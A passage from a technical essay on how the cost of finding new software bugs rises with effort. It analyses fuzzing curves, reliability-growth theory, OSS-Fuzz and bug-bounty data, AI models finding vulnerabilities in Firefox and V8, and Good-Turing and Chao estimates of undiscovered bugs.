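| Five per halving, 60 in all | the same, then flat at 60 | about 4 | over 1,024 | never |

### Why the difference matters for forecasts

Suppose a blackbox fuzzer had found 71 bugs halfway through a campaign and 100 by the end. All three patterns can fit both numbers, but they give very different predictions for what would happen if fuzzing continued.

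| Pattern of odds | Bugs after twice the inputs | After 1,024 times the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 117 | 121 |
| Even on a logarithmic scale | 129 | 393 |
| Rank law with $a=2$ | 141 | 3,200 |

The disagreement matters little for a decision about the next week of fuzzing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* recommends fuzzing until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of a vulnerability times the chance that an outsider finds or exploits it. A tester needs only a rough estimate of the next bug's cost to apply that rule. But the number of bugs left for an attacker with a thousand times the tester's resources depends almost entirely on the pattern of odds.

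### Can a good fit tell the curves apart?

A high R² over three doublings couldn't rule out square-root growth, and smaller powers are even harder to rule out. Cube-root growth would give an R² of about 98% over five doublings, slightly higher than the 97.3% that Böhme and Falk measured for vulnerabilities over that range. Even equally likely bugs can give an R² above 98% over five doublings if the measurements cover the middle of the S-shaped curve.

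Eight doublings are a better test. Equally likely bugs would then give a score of only about 95% over the main part of their S-curve, against the measured 98.6%, but sixth-root growth would also give 98.6%. Under sixth-root growth, the first four doublings would have found about three of the eight additional vulnerabilities and the last four about five, whereas a straight line would put four in each half. A benchmark of 25 programs is too small to tell these apart. The difference would matter more after another ten doublings, which would roughly triple the total under the sixth root but only double it under the straight line.

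Repeated campaigns offer another test. If each bug turns up independently, the variance of the number found is the sum, over all bugs, of the chance of having found the bug times the chance of having missed it. For rare bugs this works out as

$$\sum_i e^{-p_in}\left(1-e^{-p_in}\right)=S(2n)-S(n)$$

which is the number of bugs that the next doubling should find. With an even logarithmic spread, the scatter between campaigns should therefore stay the same as they go on. Under a rank law it should keep growing, a case that Bogachev, Gnedin and Yakubovich, in *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes*, treat for infinitely many species. Böhme and Falk plotted averages over their runs, so their charts don't show which happened. The test would also be much less clear for greybox fuzzers, because one lucky seed can open up many species at once.

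No test on past data can reveal a group of much rarer bugs. Microsoft considers a program with two groups of bugs, similar in size but one far easier to trigger. Suppose an input has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering each of 50 bugs, and a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering each of 50 others. After 10,000 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the whole first group, and the curve of bugs found has flattened at 50. Finding the first bug of the second group takes about 20 million more inputs. A tester who extrapolated the curve before then would have put the total at half its true value. Microsoft concludes that nobody can predict a fuzzing curve beyond a certain horizon, however long the fuzzer has run. This seems right unless the tester has another source of information about how likely the remaining bugs are to be triggered.

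### A discovery rate that falls as 1/t

The logarithmic curve has a simple counterpart in the rate of discovery. The $n$-th input is the first to show species $i$ if the earlier $n-1$ inputs missed it and this one doesn't, so the expected number of new species on that input is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. If the number of species between $p$ and $p+dp$ is $k\,dp/p$, the two factors of $p$ cancel:

$$\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^{n-1}\,\frac{k}{p}\,dp=k\int_0^1(1-p)^{n-1}\,dp=\frac{k}{n}$$

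The rate of discovery is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs already tried, so the total discovered grows as the logarithm of $n$. The constant $k$ is 1.44 times the number of species per halving, or about 45 in Böhme and Falk's simulation, where each machine represents one input.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a more general rate, $Cn^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the initial rate. The total number of finds levels off if $\alpha$ is above 1, grows as the logarithm of $n$ if $\alpha$ is 1, and grows as a power of $n$ if $\alpha$ is below 1. Small differences in $\alpha$ can change the total substantially. Between the first and the millionth unit of effort, the total is about $7C$ for an $\alpha$ of 1.1, $14C$ for 1, and $30C$ for 0.9.

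This $\alpha$ is easy to confuse with the exponent $a$ of a rank law. The two are related by $\alpha=1-1/a$, so a rank law with $a=2$ has a discovery rate that falls with $\alpha=0.5$, and the total number of finds grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Using 2 in place of 0.5 would wrongly predict that finds soon stop.

### The same law in reliability theory

Reliability engineers arrived at the 1/t law in the 1990s while studying how often a program will fail if programmers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. Counting only the first sighting of each bug in fuzzing has the same mathematical effect as fixing it. The failure rate of the repaired program therefore corresponds to the residual risk in fuzzing, as long as inputs rarely trigger two new bugs at once.

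In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on that failure rate. A fault that causes failures at a rate $\lambda$ survives $t$ hours of use with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after $t$ hours is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. Very frequent faults contribute little because programmers have already removed them, and very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst fault has $\lambda=1/t$ and contributes $1/(et)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. A program that started with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

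$$\frac{N}{et}$$

whatever the rates of the individual faults. After 1,000 hours, a program that started with 100 faults should fail no more than about once every 27 hours on average.

The failure rate can reach this limit only if all the faults are equally likely, and then only at one moment. If the faults' probabilities are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the failure rate is $k/t$ throughout, with the same $k$ as before. For the 1,000 species in Böhme and Falk's simulation, that is $45/t$, compared with a worst case of $368/t$.

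Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with records from several real programs. In one experiment with 31 known faults and random test data, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum the limit implies. The one that fell far short came from a fault that a repair had introduced. For a telephone switch, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped when engineers installed switches at new sites and customers used them in new ways. These comparisons support $k/t$ as an upper limit on the failure rate, but they don't show that failure rates follow it.

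Brady, Anderson and Ball made that stronger claim in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, using methods from thermodynamics. They also started by proving an upper limit proportional to $1/t$, then argued that the failure rate of a large system stays close to $k/t$ over a wide range of $t$, so the number of remaining bugs falls only with the logarithm of the testing done.

The upper limit is sound, but the second step doesn't hold in general. Suppose there are 1,000 bugs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being triggered by any given test. If the failure rate followed $k/t$, its product with $t$ would be constant. Instead, the product is about 90 after 100,000 tests, 368 after a million and less than 1 after ten million. The second step needs the assumption that the bugs' odds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

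The evidence for that assumption comes from E. N. Adams's records of failures in IBM mainframe software. According to Brady and colleagues, the density of bugs in these records was proportional to $p^{-1.5}$ among the more frequent bugs and to $p^{-1}$ among the rarer ones. The first pattern is a rank law with $a=2$, which would make the number of bugs found grow as the square root of testing effort. The second is the even spread on a logarithmic scale. If bugs in fuzzed programs were similar, the cost of each new bug would rise gradually at first and exponentially later.

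Anderson used the 1/t law to argue that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. If hiding the code makes every bug seven times harder for everyone to find, testers remove fewer bugs, but an attacker still needs just as long to find one of those left. The argument relies on the bugs' discovery rates being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Dividing every rate by seven shifts them all by the same distance on that scale, which leaves the spread even.

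### Why bugs might be spread this way

An input often has to pass several checks to reach a bug, and its chance of reaching the bug is the product of its chances of passing each check. In the "bad!" example, each additional character that a blackbox fuzzer must guess makes success 256 times less likely. The chances of reaching bugs behind one, two, three and four such checks would be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

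Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, model a program as a branching tree, where the chance of reaching a piece of code is the product of the chances of taking each branch on the way. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and sums of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. The chances of reaching code deep in the tree should therefore follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They tested this on a program of over 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, and found that a log-normal fitted how often each block of code ran. The blocks that contained 28 known faults ran about as often as other blocks, so the faults seemed to be scattered through the program roughly at random.

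They also cite an analysis by Mullen in which a log-normal fitted Adams's IBM data better than a power law did. This is consistent with Brady and colleagues' reading of the same data, because a log-normal's density falls more steeply than $1/p$ among the frequent bugs and exactly as $1/p$ at the peak of its bell curve in $\log p$.

A wide bell curve is almost flat near its peak, so the discovery curve is almost straight there. For large operating systems, Mullen's bell curves had standard deviations of around 3 in natural logarithms, or a little over four doublings. At that width, each doubling near the peak finds about 9% of all the bugs in the program. The yield is about a third lower four doublings past the peak, and then falls fast. A tester who measured eight doublings around the peak would see a nearly straight line and overestimate how many bugs the next eight would find.

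### Greybox fuzzers

All of these derivations assume fixed odds, but Böhme and Falk's experiments used greybox fuzzers, whose odds change during a run. Böhme and Falk acknowledge that their analysis covers only blackbox fuzzing, and they rely on the similarity between the simulated and measured curves to extend it to greybox fuzzing. This similarity is weak support, since quite different patterns of odds produce similar curves.

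The "bad!" program shows how much the assumption can matter. Each additional character multiplies a blackbox fuzzer's work by 256, but a greybox fuzzer needs only 1,024 more inputs for each character than for the one before. On this program, the total number of inputs the greybox fuzzer needs therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of characters matched, rather than exponentially.

Yet the measured greybox curves slowed down about as much as the blackbox model predicts. One possible reason is that coverage feedback helps only where progress towards a bug also runs new code. In the web server that crashes when one field equals 4,312, getting closer to that number runs no new code, so once the fuzzer has reached the function, it has to hit the number by luck, much as a blackbox fuzzer would. Microsoft suggests that the same equations can describe a fuzzer that learns, if clusters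 of 3 to 15 bugs replace single bugs. Finding the first bug in a cluster would make the rest easy to find, but the effort needed to reach each new cluster would still depend on how the probabilities of finding the clusters are distributed.

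## Does the same rising cost appear in continuous fuzzing, bug bounties and AI bug finding?

New bugs also get harder to find outside the laboratory, but field data rarely follow one smooth curve. The 2020 experiments kept the program and the fuzzer the same. In practice, developers keep adding code, and people and tools that find different bugs keep joining the search. Each of these changes makes some undiscovered bugs easy to find.

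### Continuous fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz builds the latest version of each project, usually once a day, and fuzzes it for a short session. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million of these sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%, and the share fell below 5% at the 26th. It then stayed around a median of 2.19% up to session 2,263, where they ended the count. At one session a day, the average project would get a new bug report on about eight days a year.

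If the rate had fallen as 1/t from its initial 36%, it would have reached 1.4% at the 26th session and 0.02% at the last one. The actual rate at the last session was more than a hundred times higher. The measure flattens the curve somewhat because it counts a project once per session, however many bugs the session finds, and so understates how many bugs the early sessions found. But that can't explain why the rate stopped falling.

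The 2.19% probably depends more on how fast new code introduces bugs than on how much fuzzing it takes to find old ones. Shirai and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported. Shirai and colleagues' own data fit this. In sessions that found a bug, coverage rose 52% of the time and fell 28% of the time, while in sessions that found nothing, it usually didn't change. A fall in coverage most likely means that developers had just changed a lot of code. If developers add bugs at a steady pace, a fuzzer will find them at a fairly steady pace, even if each further bug in any single version of the program takes much more fuzzing to find.

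Shirai and colleagues also report that median coverage rose roughly linearly over the sessions, whereas experiments on fixed programs show logarithmic growth. This is weak evidence against logarithmic growth, because coverage hardly rose in a typical project. The median correlation between coverage and the number of sessions within a project was only 0.006. The rising median may partly reflect which projects had been in OSS-Fuzz long enough to be counted at the later sessions.

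The rate of finding bugs doesn't decline smoothly in individual projects either. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, plotted the running total of bugs for every project with more than 200 of them, and often saw long flat stretches broken by sudden bursts. They point out that greybox fuzzers' search methods are known for getting stuck and then breaking through, as AFL seems to have done in libxml2. The system that runs OSS-Fuzz also gives more hardware to fuzzers that are reaching new code, which makes both the bursts and the flat stretches more pronounced.

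Bugs can also hide other bugs. About 11% of the bugs checked for this were "fuzz blockers", which crash the program so often that the fuzzer seldom reaches the code behind them. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix a blocker, compared with 4 for other bugs. Fixing one could well lead to a burst of new finds, so a period with few new bugs may only mean that a blocker is hiding others.

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of five days to detect a bug after developers introduced it. They describe the waiting times as exponentially distributed and see this as support for the exponential cost of fuzzing. But waiting times follow an exponential distribution when every bug has the same constant chance of turning up, which is the "equally likely" case, where the cost doesn't rise exponentially. The statistical test they cite also has a tiny p-value, which would normally mean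 that the data don't fit the distribution. The medians for different types of bug are better evidence that bugs differ in rarity, ranging from 0.6 days for fuzz blockers to 34 days for bugs that the fuzzer can't reliably reproduce.

### What an extra vulnerability costs

Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, estimated how many fuzzing sessions it takes to find a vulnerability. They trained a model to predict the days on which developers had introduced vulnerabilities, then simulated running extra fuzzing sessions after those days, using data on 968 vulnerabilities in 15 projects. They compared five rules for deciding how many extra sessions to run, and the number of sessions per vulnerability ranged from 91.6 to 679.8. At OSS-Fuzz's common setting of ten minutes a session, that is roughly 15 to 113 hours.

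The rise is much steeper than these averages show. The table lists four of the rules in order of total sessions, and its last column gives the extra sessions per extra vulnerability, compared with the row above.

| Rule | Sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability | Sessions per extra vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 11,084 | 121 | 91.6 | – |
| Median | 35,925 | 209 | 171.9 | 282 |
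| Proportional to lines changed | 38,334 | 213 | 180.0 | 602 |
| Random | 188,985 | 278 | 679.8 | 2,318 |

The fifth rule, a more complex regression, used more sessions than the simple one and found fewer vulnerabilities. Between the top and bottom rows, 17 times as many sessions found 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities. Even the rule that used the most sessions missed 71% of the vulnerabilities.

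Kato and colleagues ran their simulation without a fuzzer. They assumed that a vulnerability which OSS-Fuzz took 40 days to report would need exactly 40 extra sessions, and counted it as found if the rule called for at least that many. The rising cost therefore reflects how long the real waits were, and some of those waits may have ended because developers changed the code, not because the fuzzer had tried enough inputs. Much of the cost also comes from false alarms, since under every rule at least 97% of the decisions to fuzz more led to no discovery. The rule with the lowest cost keeps it low partly by stopping early, which is sensible for a tight budget but leaves more of the slow vulnerabilities in place.

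### Do fuzzers run dry while crowds keep finding bugs?

Some companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outside researchers for each vulnerability they report. Lohn and Jackson concluded that fuzzers run out of new bugs within months but crowds of bounty hunters don't, a conclusion that rests on confusing two kinds of exponent. They based it on their formula for the discovery rate, $R=Ct^{-\alpha}$, in which the total number of bugs found levels off only when $\alpha$ is above 1. They put $\alpha$ at 2 to 4 for blackbox fuzzers that mutate existing files, and at about 0.4 for a bounty crowd.

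The fuzzing figure comes from *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing* (Zhao and Liu, 2016). Zhao and Liu collected 4,000 crashes from 363 bugs in several Linux programs and modelled each bug's odds with a rank law. Their estimates of its exponent $a$ include 2.21 for FFmpeg and 3.53 for the image tool jpegtran. Lohn and Jackson used these values of $a$ as if they were $\alpha$. The conversion $\alpha=1-1/a$ turns the range of 2 to 4 into 0.5 to 0.75.

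| Searcher | $\alpha$ | Total finds grow as | Ten times the searching multiplies finds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, as Lohn and Jackson have it | 2 to 4 | a curve that levels off | little more than 1 |
| Fuzzer, converted | 0.5 to 0.75 | $n^{0.5}$ to $n^{0.25}$ | 3.2 to 1.8 |
| Bounty crowd | 0.4 | $t^{0.6}$ | 4.0 |

The correction greatly changes the forecasts. Lohn and Jackson's figures for FFmpeg imply about 36 vulnerabilities in 18 days, and on their curve the fuzzer would then find only about six more, however long it ran. With Zhao and Liu's exponent used as they intended, the same fuzzer would reach a total of about 140 in a year and 400 in ten years. Lohn and Jackson's typical crowd would find about 100 in its first year and 420 in ten years. The two ten-year totals are close only by coincidence, because they concern different software and are extrapolated far beyond short records.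 But the data provide no evidence that fuzzers stop finding vulnerabilities while crowds continue to find them.

Zhao and Liu's exponents are rough. They chose each one so that a simulated campaign would find as many bugs as the real campaign had, so the match at the end is not evidence that the exponents are right. The shape of the curve along the way is a fairer test, and the simulated curve matched the real one closely for five of the six programs but poorly for the tracing tool autotrace. If the odds are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, $\alpha$ is 1 and the number of bugs found grows even more slowly than the table's converted row suggests.

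### Why crowds slow down

The crowd's exponent comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), a study of 35 public bounty programs on the platform HackerOne. Most programs got the majority of their reports within weeks of launch. After that, the weekly number fell roughly as $t^{-0.4}$, with an R² of 79%, a much looser fit than in the fuzzing experiments. In Twitter's program, by contrast, people kept finding bugs at an almost constant rate.

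This $t$ counts weeks since the program's launch, not hours of work. Researchers leave for newer programs, where the easy bugs haven't been found yet. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. They had no data on how long anyone spent searching. Some, perhaps most, of the decline could therefore come from fewer people looking rather than from bugs getting harder to find, so the 0.4 isn't directly comparable with an exponent measured per fuzzing input.

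The records of individual researchers are more informative. Within one program, the frequency of a researcher's $k$-th find fell roughly as $k^{-1.85}$, so fourth finds were less than a third as common as second finds. Rewards grew with $k$, but too slowly to make up for this decline. Across all programs, the frequency fell only as $k^{-1.05}$. A researcher who has run out of ideas in one program can find more bugs in another.

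For a company running a bug bounty, the fresh start comes from new researchers. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs grew with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so bounty programs with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. They explain that each person finds bugs that others miss because people have different skills and habits of mind. A second machine running the same fuzzer searches in the same way as the first, and doubling the number of machines in the 2020 experiments added about one bug in 25 programs.

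The 1.10 probably overstates the effect of adding researchers. It comes from comparing different programs, and a large program with many bugs and generous rewards would attract more researchers anyway. Doubling the number of researchers in a given program might achieve much less. Still, this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and machines.

### AI models in heavily fuzzed code

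AI models that read source code search very differently from fuzzers, and in 2026 they found many flaws in code that fuzzers had tested for years. The clearest case is the FFmpeg vulnerability, which went undetected through five million runs of the faulty line. A fuzzer triggers it only by happening to produce a frame with 65,536 slices. A reader of the code who notices the decoder's special marker only has to check what happens when a real slice gets that number.

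*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search for vulnerabilities while a fuzzer runs in the background. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects, all of which were on OSS-Fuzz or set up in the same way. In one case, the code that connects OSS-Fuzz to the project called a conversion function that always sets aside a large enough buffer for the output. A fuzzer that goes through that function will never overflow the buffer, however long it runs, but the agents noticed that other callers could. In a separate test on 40 known vulnerabilities, a version of the system without the AI-guided search found 19, none of them hard.

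The largest published count is for the Firefox browser. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla, the browser's maker, as saying that a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. According to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, these included a 15-year-old flaw in the handling of one HTML element and a 20-year-old flaw in a language for transforming documents. Both were already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it.

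The later search found 12 times as many bugs as the earlier one. If both models had followed the same curve, it should have found fewer, because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus 4.6 could find most easily. The quoted announcement doesn't give the effort behind either number, so a much larger search could explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it if each doubling of effort finds the same number of bugs. For example, if Opus 4.6 had found its 22 bugs at a rate of five per doubling, it would have needed 54 more doublings to find another 271.

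The models find bugs in other browsers too. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reports that agents found 40 bugs in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, by starting from known bugs and looking for similar ones. Only three duplicated other people's reports. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents trying to reproduce known vulnerabilities accidentally found two unknown ones in V8. Google paid $20,000 for one.

### Do repeated AI runs find the same bugs?

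A model can answer the same question differently each time, so running it again may find something new. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured how much by having five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models each search ten small JavaScript programs five times. They compared the reports with those of a conventional code scanner sold by Snyk, their employer.

When a model found something that the scanner had also found, it usually found it in every run. Of 158 such findings, 134 turned up in all five runs. A single run would have found at least 139 of them on average, so the other four runs added little.

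The models also reported 161 things that the scanner hadn't. Of these, 80 turned up in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five. From the full counts, one can calculate the average number of different reports from one run, from two runs combined, and so on.

| Runs combined | Different extra reports | Added by the last run | What a 1/n decline would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
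| 2 | 104 | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 127 | 23 | 24 |
| 4 | 145 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 161 | 16 | 14 |

The number of new reports per run falls almost exactly as 1/n, the same decline that produces an exponential cost in fuzzing. But five runs are too few to establish a law, and some of the reports may not be real bugs. In one program, all 25 runs falsely reported a database attack on a function that only prints its input. In another, all 25 reported an attack of the same kind that the scanner had missed and that is probably real. A report that appears in every run can therefore still be false, and nobody has checked how many of the 80 reports that appeared only once are true.

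Spending more per run with the same model barely raised the share of the scanner's findings that it matched. For Opus 4.6, a higher effort setting doubled the cost from about 6 cents to 12 and raised the share from 68.0% to 68.2%. For Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, spending 54% more raised it from 80.9% to 81.3%. Switching from Opus to Sonnet at the lower setting cost 2 cents more and raised the share by 13 percentage points, although Sonnet also produced far more reports outside the scanner's list. The programs were tiny, and extra spending might help more in longer searches of large programs.

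*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four plugins for the website system WordPress. Each plugin had one confirmed vulnerability, and every combination of model, plugin and prompt was run three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the flaw in 63% of attempts. No model found the flaw in a plugin called Responsive Lightbox in 90 attempts.

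Their figures imply that running each prompt three times raised Claude's score from 63% to 75%, if a flaw counts as found when any of the three runs found it. Claude gave the same result all three times in 15 of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. Given that and its 63% success rate, it must have found the flaw at least once with every prompt in three of the four plugins. In the fourth, Responsive Lightbox, it missed the flaw in all 15 runs. More runs with the same prompts would have raised the score only if some of them had found that flaw, and nothing in those 15 runs suggests that they would, although a newer model might find it at once.

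### Does a better method restart the curve?

This evidence may mean that the cost of finding each new bug rises separately for each search method, and that a better method starts again at a low cost. Mozilla's numbers support this reading, as do the bounty researchers who find bugs that others missed. Alternatively, Hamelin's point about smarter fuzzers may apply to every method, so that each one only delays the rising cost. The repeated Claude runs support this second reading, as do the researchers who stop finding new bugs within a program.

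Both seem right. A change of method changes every bug's odds of being found, which restarts the cost curve. The cost of each new bug then rises again as the new method runs out of bugs that it finds easily.

Compilers, which translate source code into something a computer can run, have already gone through one such cycle. Csmith, which writes random C programs, once exposed many bugs in the compilers GCC and Clang but now rarely finds new ones. In *FunFuzz*, Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos (2026) had a language model write the test programs instead and found 119 bugs, of which developers confirmed 80. They warn that language models tend to write repetitive programs and that such searches often stagnate. To counter this, they ran several searches side by side, much as a bug bounty draws on many people searching separately. Each search started from different instructions,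 and the searches exchanged their best programs only occasionally.

It is unclear whether successive methods are emptying a common pool of bugs. A program has a finite number of bugs, so if each new method finds a large share of those left, later methods should find fewer and fewer, even early on, when bugs are easiest to find. Mozilla is optimistic about this. In the announcement quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, it writes that it has found no category of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. But a model that can find every kind of bug can still miss many examples of each. One search that found 271 bugs can't show whether 30 or 3,000 are left. Having several more models search the same code, and recording the effort, would be a better test.

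### Defending against a different method

A defender's fuzzing protects well against an attacker with the same fuzzer and may protect badly against one who searches differently. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one of the defender's inputs triggers bug $i$, and $q_i$ the chance that one attempt by the attacker finds it. If the defender fixes everything that turns up in $n$ inputs, the expected number of unfixed bugs that the attacker's next attempt finds is

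$$\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)^n$$

If the attacker uses the same fuzzer, $q_i$ equals $p_i$ and this is close to the residual risk. The defender has already removed the bugs that the attacker would be most likely to find. If $q_i$ is unrelated to $p_i$, the bugs the defender has removed are a random selection for the attacker.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs in 20 groups of five, and the defender's fuzzer is half as likely to hit a bug in each group as one in the group before. The defender has found 40 bugs, and doubling the total fuzzing finds five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer is then half as likely to succeed on each attempt as before. An attacker with an unrelated method has 55 bugs left to find instead of 60, so their chance falls by only 8%. To halve that attacker's chance, the defender would have to cut the remaining bugs from 60 to 30, which takes 64 times the original amount of fuzzing.

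Real methods lie between these extremes, since a careless mistake in a heavily used part of the program is easy for everyone to find. Only three of the 40 bugs in V8 were duplicates, which suggests that the overlap is small. But this count understates the overlap, because bugs that others had found and Google had already fixed could no longer show up as duplicates.

Using the same method as an attacker, but far more often, doesn't fully protect a company either. Zhao and Liu simulated an attacker with 10,000 fuzzing runs against a company with 300,000 runs of the same fuzzer. The attacker still found, on average, two bugs in FFmpeg and one in the PDF viewer xpdf that the company had missed. In their data, rare bugs like these were about as likely to be exploitable as common ones.

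Lohn and Jackson argue from their curves that a defender who wants to leave few vulnerabilities for attackers should prefer a faster tool to a more creative one, because creative tools keep finding vulnerabilities and could flood everyone with them. This makes sense only if attackers don't have the creative tool, since otherwise they can find the vulnerabilities whether or not the defender looks.

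The case for using a variety of fuzzers also applies to other methods, and a defender should try a new one as soon as it appears. In Zhao and Liu's simulations, every campaign found much the same bugs first, while the later bugs varied. A defender who gets a new tool before attackers do can therefore remove most of the bugs that the attackers would have found first. Mozilla had that chance with Mythos Preview, and needed more than 100 people to write and deliver the fixes.

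## How can one estimate what testing has not found?

Statisticians estimate what a sample has missed by counting the things that appear in it only once or twice. If a fuzzer's odds of finding each thing stay fixed, their formulas give a good estimate of the chance that the next input shows something new. They give only a minimum for the number of things still unseen, and no formula can give a maximum without further assumptions.

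### From codebreaking to fuzzing

The idea comes from Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Part of each message's key was a group of three letters that the sender picked from a printed book. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, senders favored some places in the book, such as the top left corner of a page. To estimate how likely the next message was to use a group they had never seen, Turing and his assistant, I. J. Good, divided the number of groups seen exactly once by the number of messages solved. Good published the method in 1953.

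The Fuzzing Book checks this method with a simulation. In 2,000 simulated messages, 1,009 of the 17,576 possible groups appeared, 802 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next message uses a new group is therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Ecologists also need to estimate how many species they have not found. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once and 74 only twice, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Ecologists have since developed formulas for such estimates, and in 2018 Böhme applied them to fuzzing.

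For most estimates in Böhme's framework, the fuzzer only has to record the number of inputs $n$, the number of species found $S(n)$, and the numbers of singletons $f_1$ and doubletons $f_2$. He built the formulas into a version of AFL that shows the estimates while the campaign runs. In his libjpeg-turbo campaign, a species is a path through the program together with whether the program crashed.

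### The chance that the next input is new

Turing and Good's formula, now called the Good-Turing estimate, is easiest to understand by setting aside one input at a time. An input's species is missing from the other $n-1$ inputs only if that species is a singleton. Of the $n$ inputs one could set aside, $f_1$ would therefore have been new to the rest, so the estimated discovery probability is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

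In the made-up sample of ten inputs to an image reader, paths C, D and E were singletons, so the estimate is 30%.

The algebra gives the same answer. Species $i$ is a singleton if one of the $n$ inputs shows it and the others miss it, which happens with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up over all species and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

This is the chance that the $n$-th input was new, averaged over all possible campaigns. The tester wants the chance that input $n+1$ will be new, which is slightly lower because one more input has already been tried. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by about $2f_2/n^2$. After 12 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, this excess is a few billionths of the estimate.

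Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, treat this small excess as a safety margin and call $f_1/n$ a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally likely bugs and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, yet the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the runs. A bound for one particular campaign therefore needs an added margin for sampling error.

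With fixed odds and plenty of singletons, that margin is small. For the 447 singletons AFL had after 12 hours, it would be about 5% of the estimate in either direction. A guarantee that holds for every set of odds is much weaker. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite proofs that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For 63.6 million inputs, $1/\sqrt n$ is about $1.3\cdot10^{-4}$, or 18 times the estimate.

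Lee and Böhme also worked out the exact expected value of the discovery probability. It is an alternating sum of the expected numbers of species seen once, twice, three times and so on, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The Good-Turing formula, from 1953, is the first term. Using all the terms almost removes the bias but makes the estimate far too noisy. A program that searched for better combinations of terms cut the mean squared error to about 80% of Good-Turing's, which reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

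When the species are branches, one input can run many of them, so $f_1/n$ estimates the expected number of new branches on the next input, called the coverage rate. The chance of at least one new branch can't be higher than that number. Böhme instead divides $f_1$ by the total number of sightings of all species, which estimates the share of sightings that would be new. If an input runs 1,000 branches on average, the result is 1,000 times smaller than $f_1/n$, and a tester who took it for the chance of a new branch per input could badly underestimate that chance.

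### How many species are there in all?

Anne Chao's estimate of the species richness, from 1984, also uses the doubletons. Leaving out a correction that hardly matters in large samples, it is

$$\hat S=S(n)+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The second term is a minimum for the number of unseen species, $f_0$. To see why, let $\lambda_i=np_i$ be the number of times species $i$ should turn up in $n$ inputs. For a rare species, the chances of turning up zero times, once and twice are about $e^{-\lambda_i}$, $\lambda_ie^{-\lambda_i}$ and $\tfrac12\lambda_i^2e^{-\lambda_i}$. Now average over all species, weighting each by its chance of being unseen. The average of $\lambda$ is $f_1/f_0$ and the average of $\lambda^2$ is $2f_2/f_0$, using the expected values of the counts. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

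$$\frac{2f_2}{f_0}\ge\left(\frac{f_1}{f_0}\right)^2\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f_0\ge\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The minimum equals the true number only if the unseen and barely seen species are all equally likely. The more these species differ in rarity, the further the minimum falls below it.

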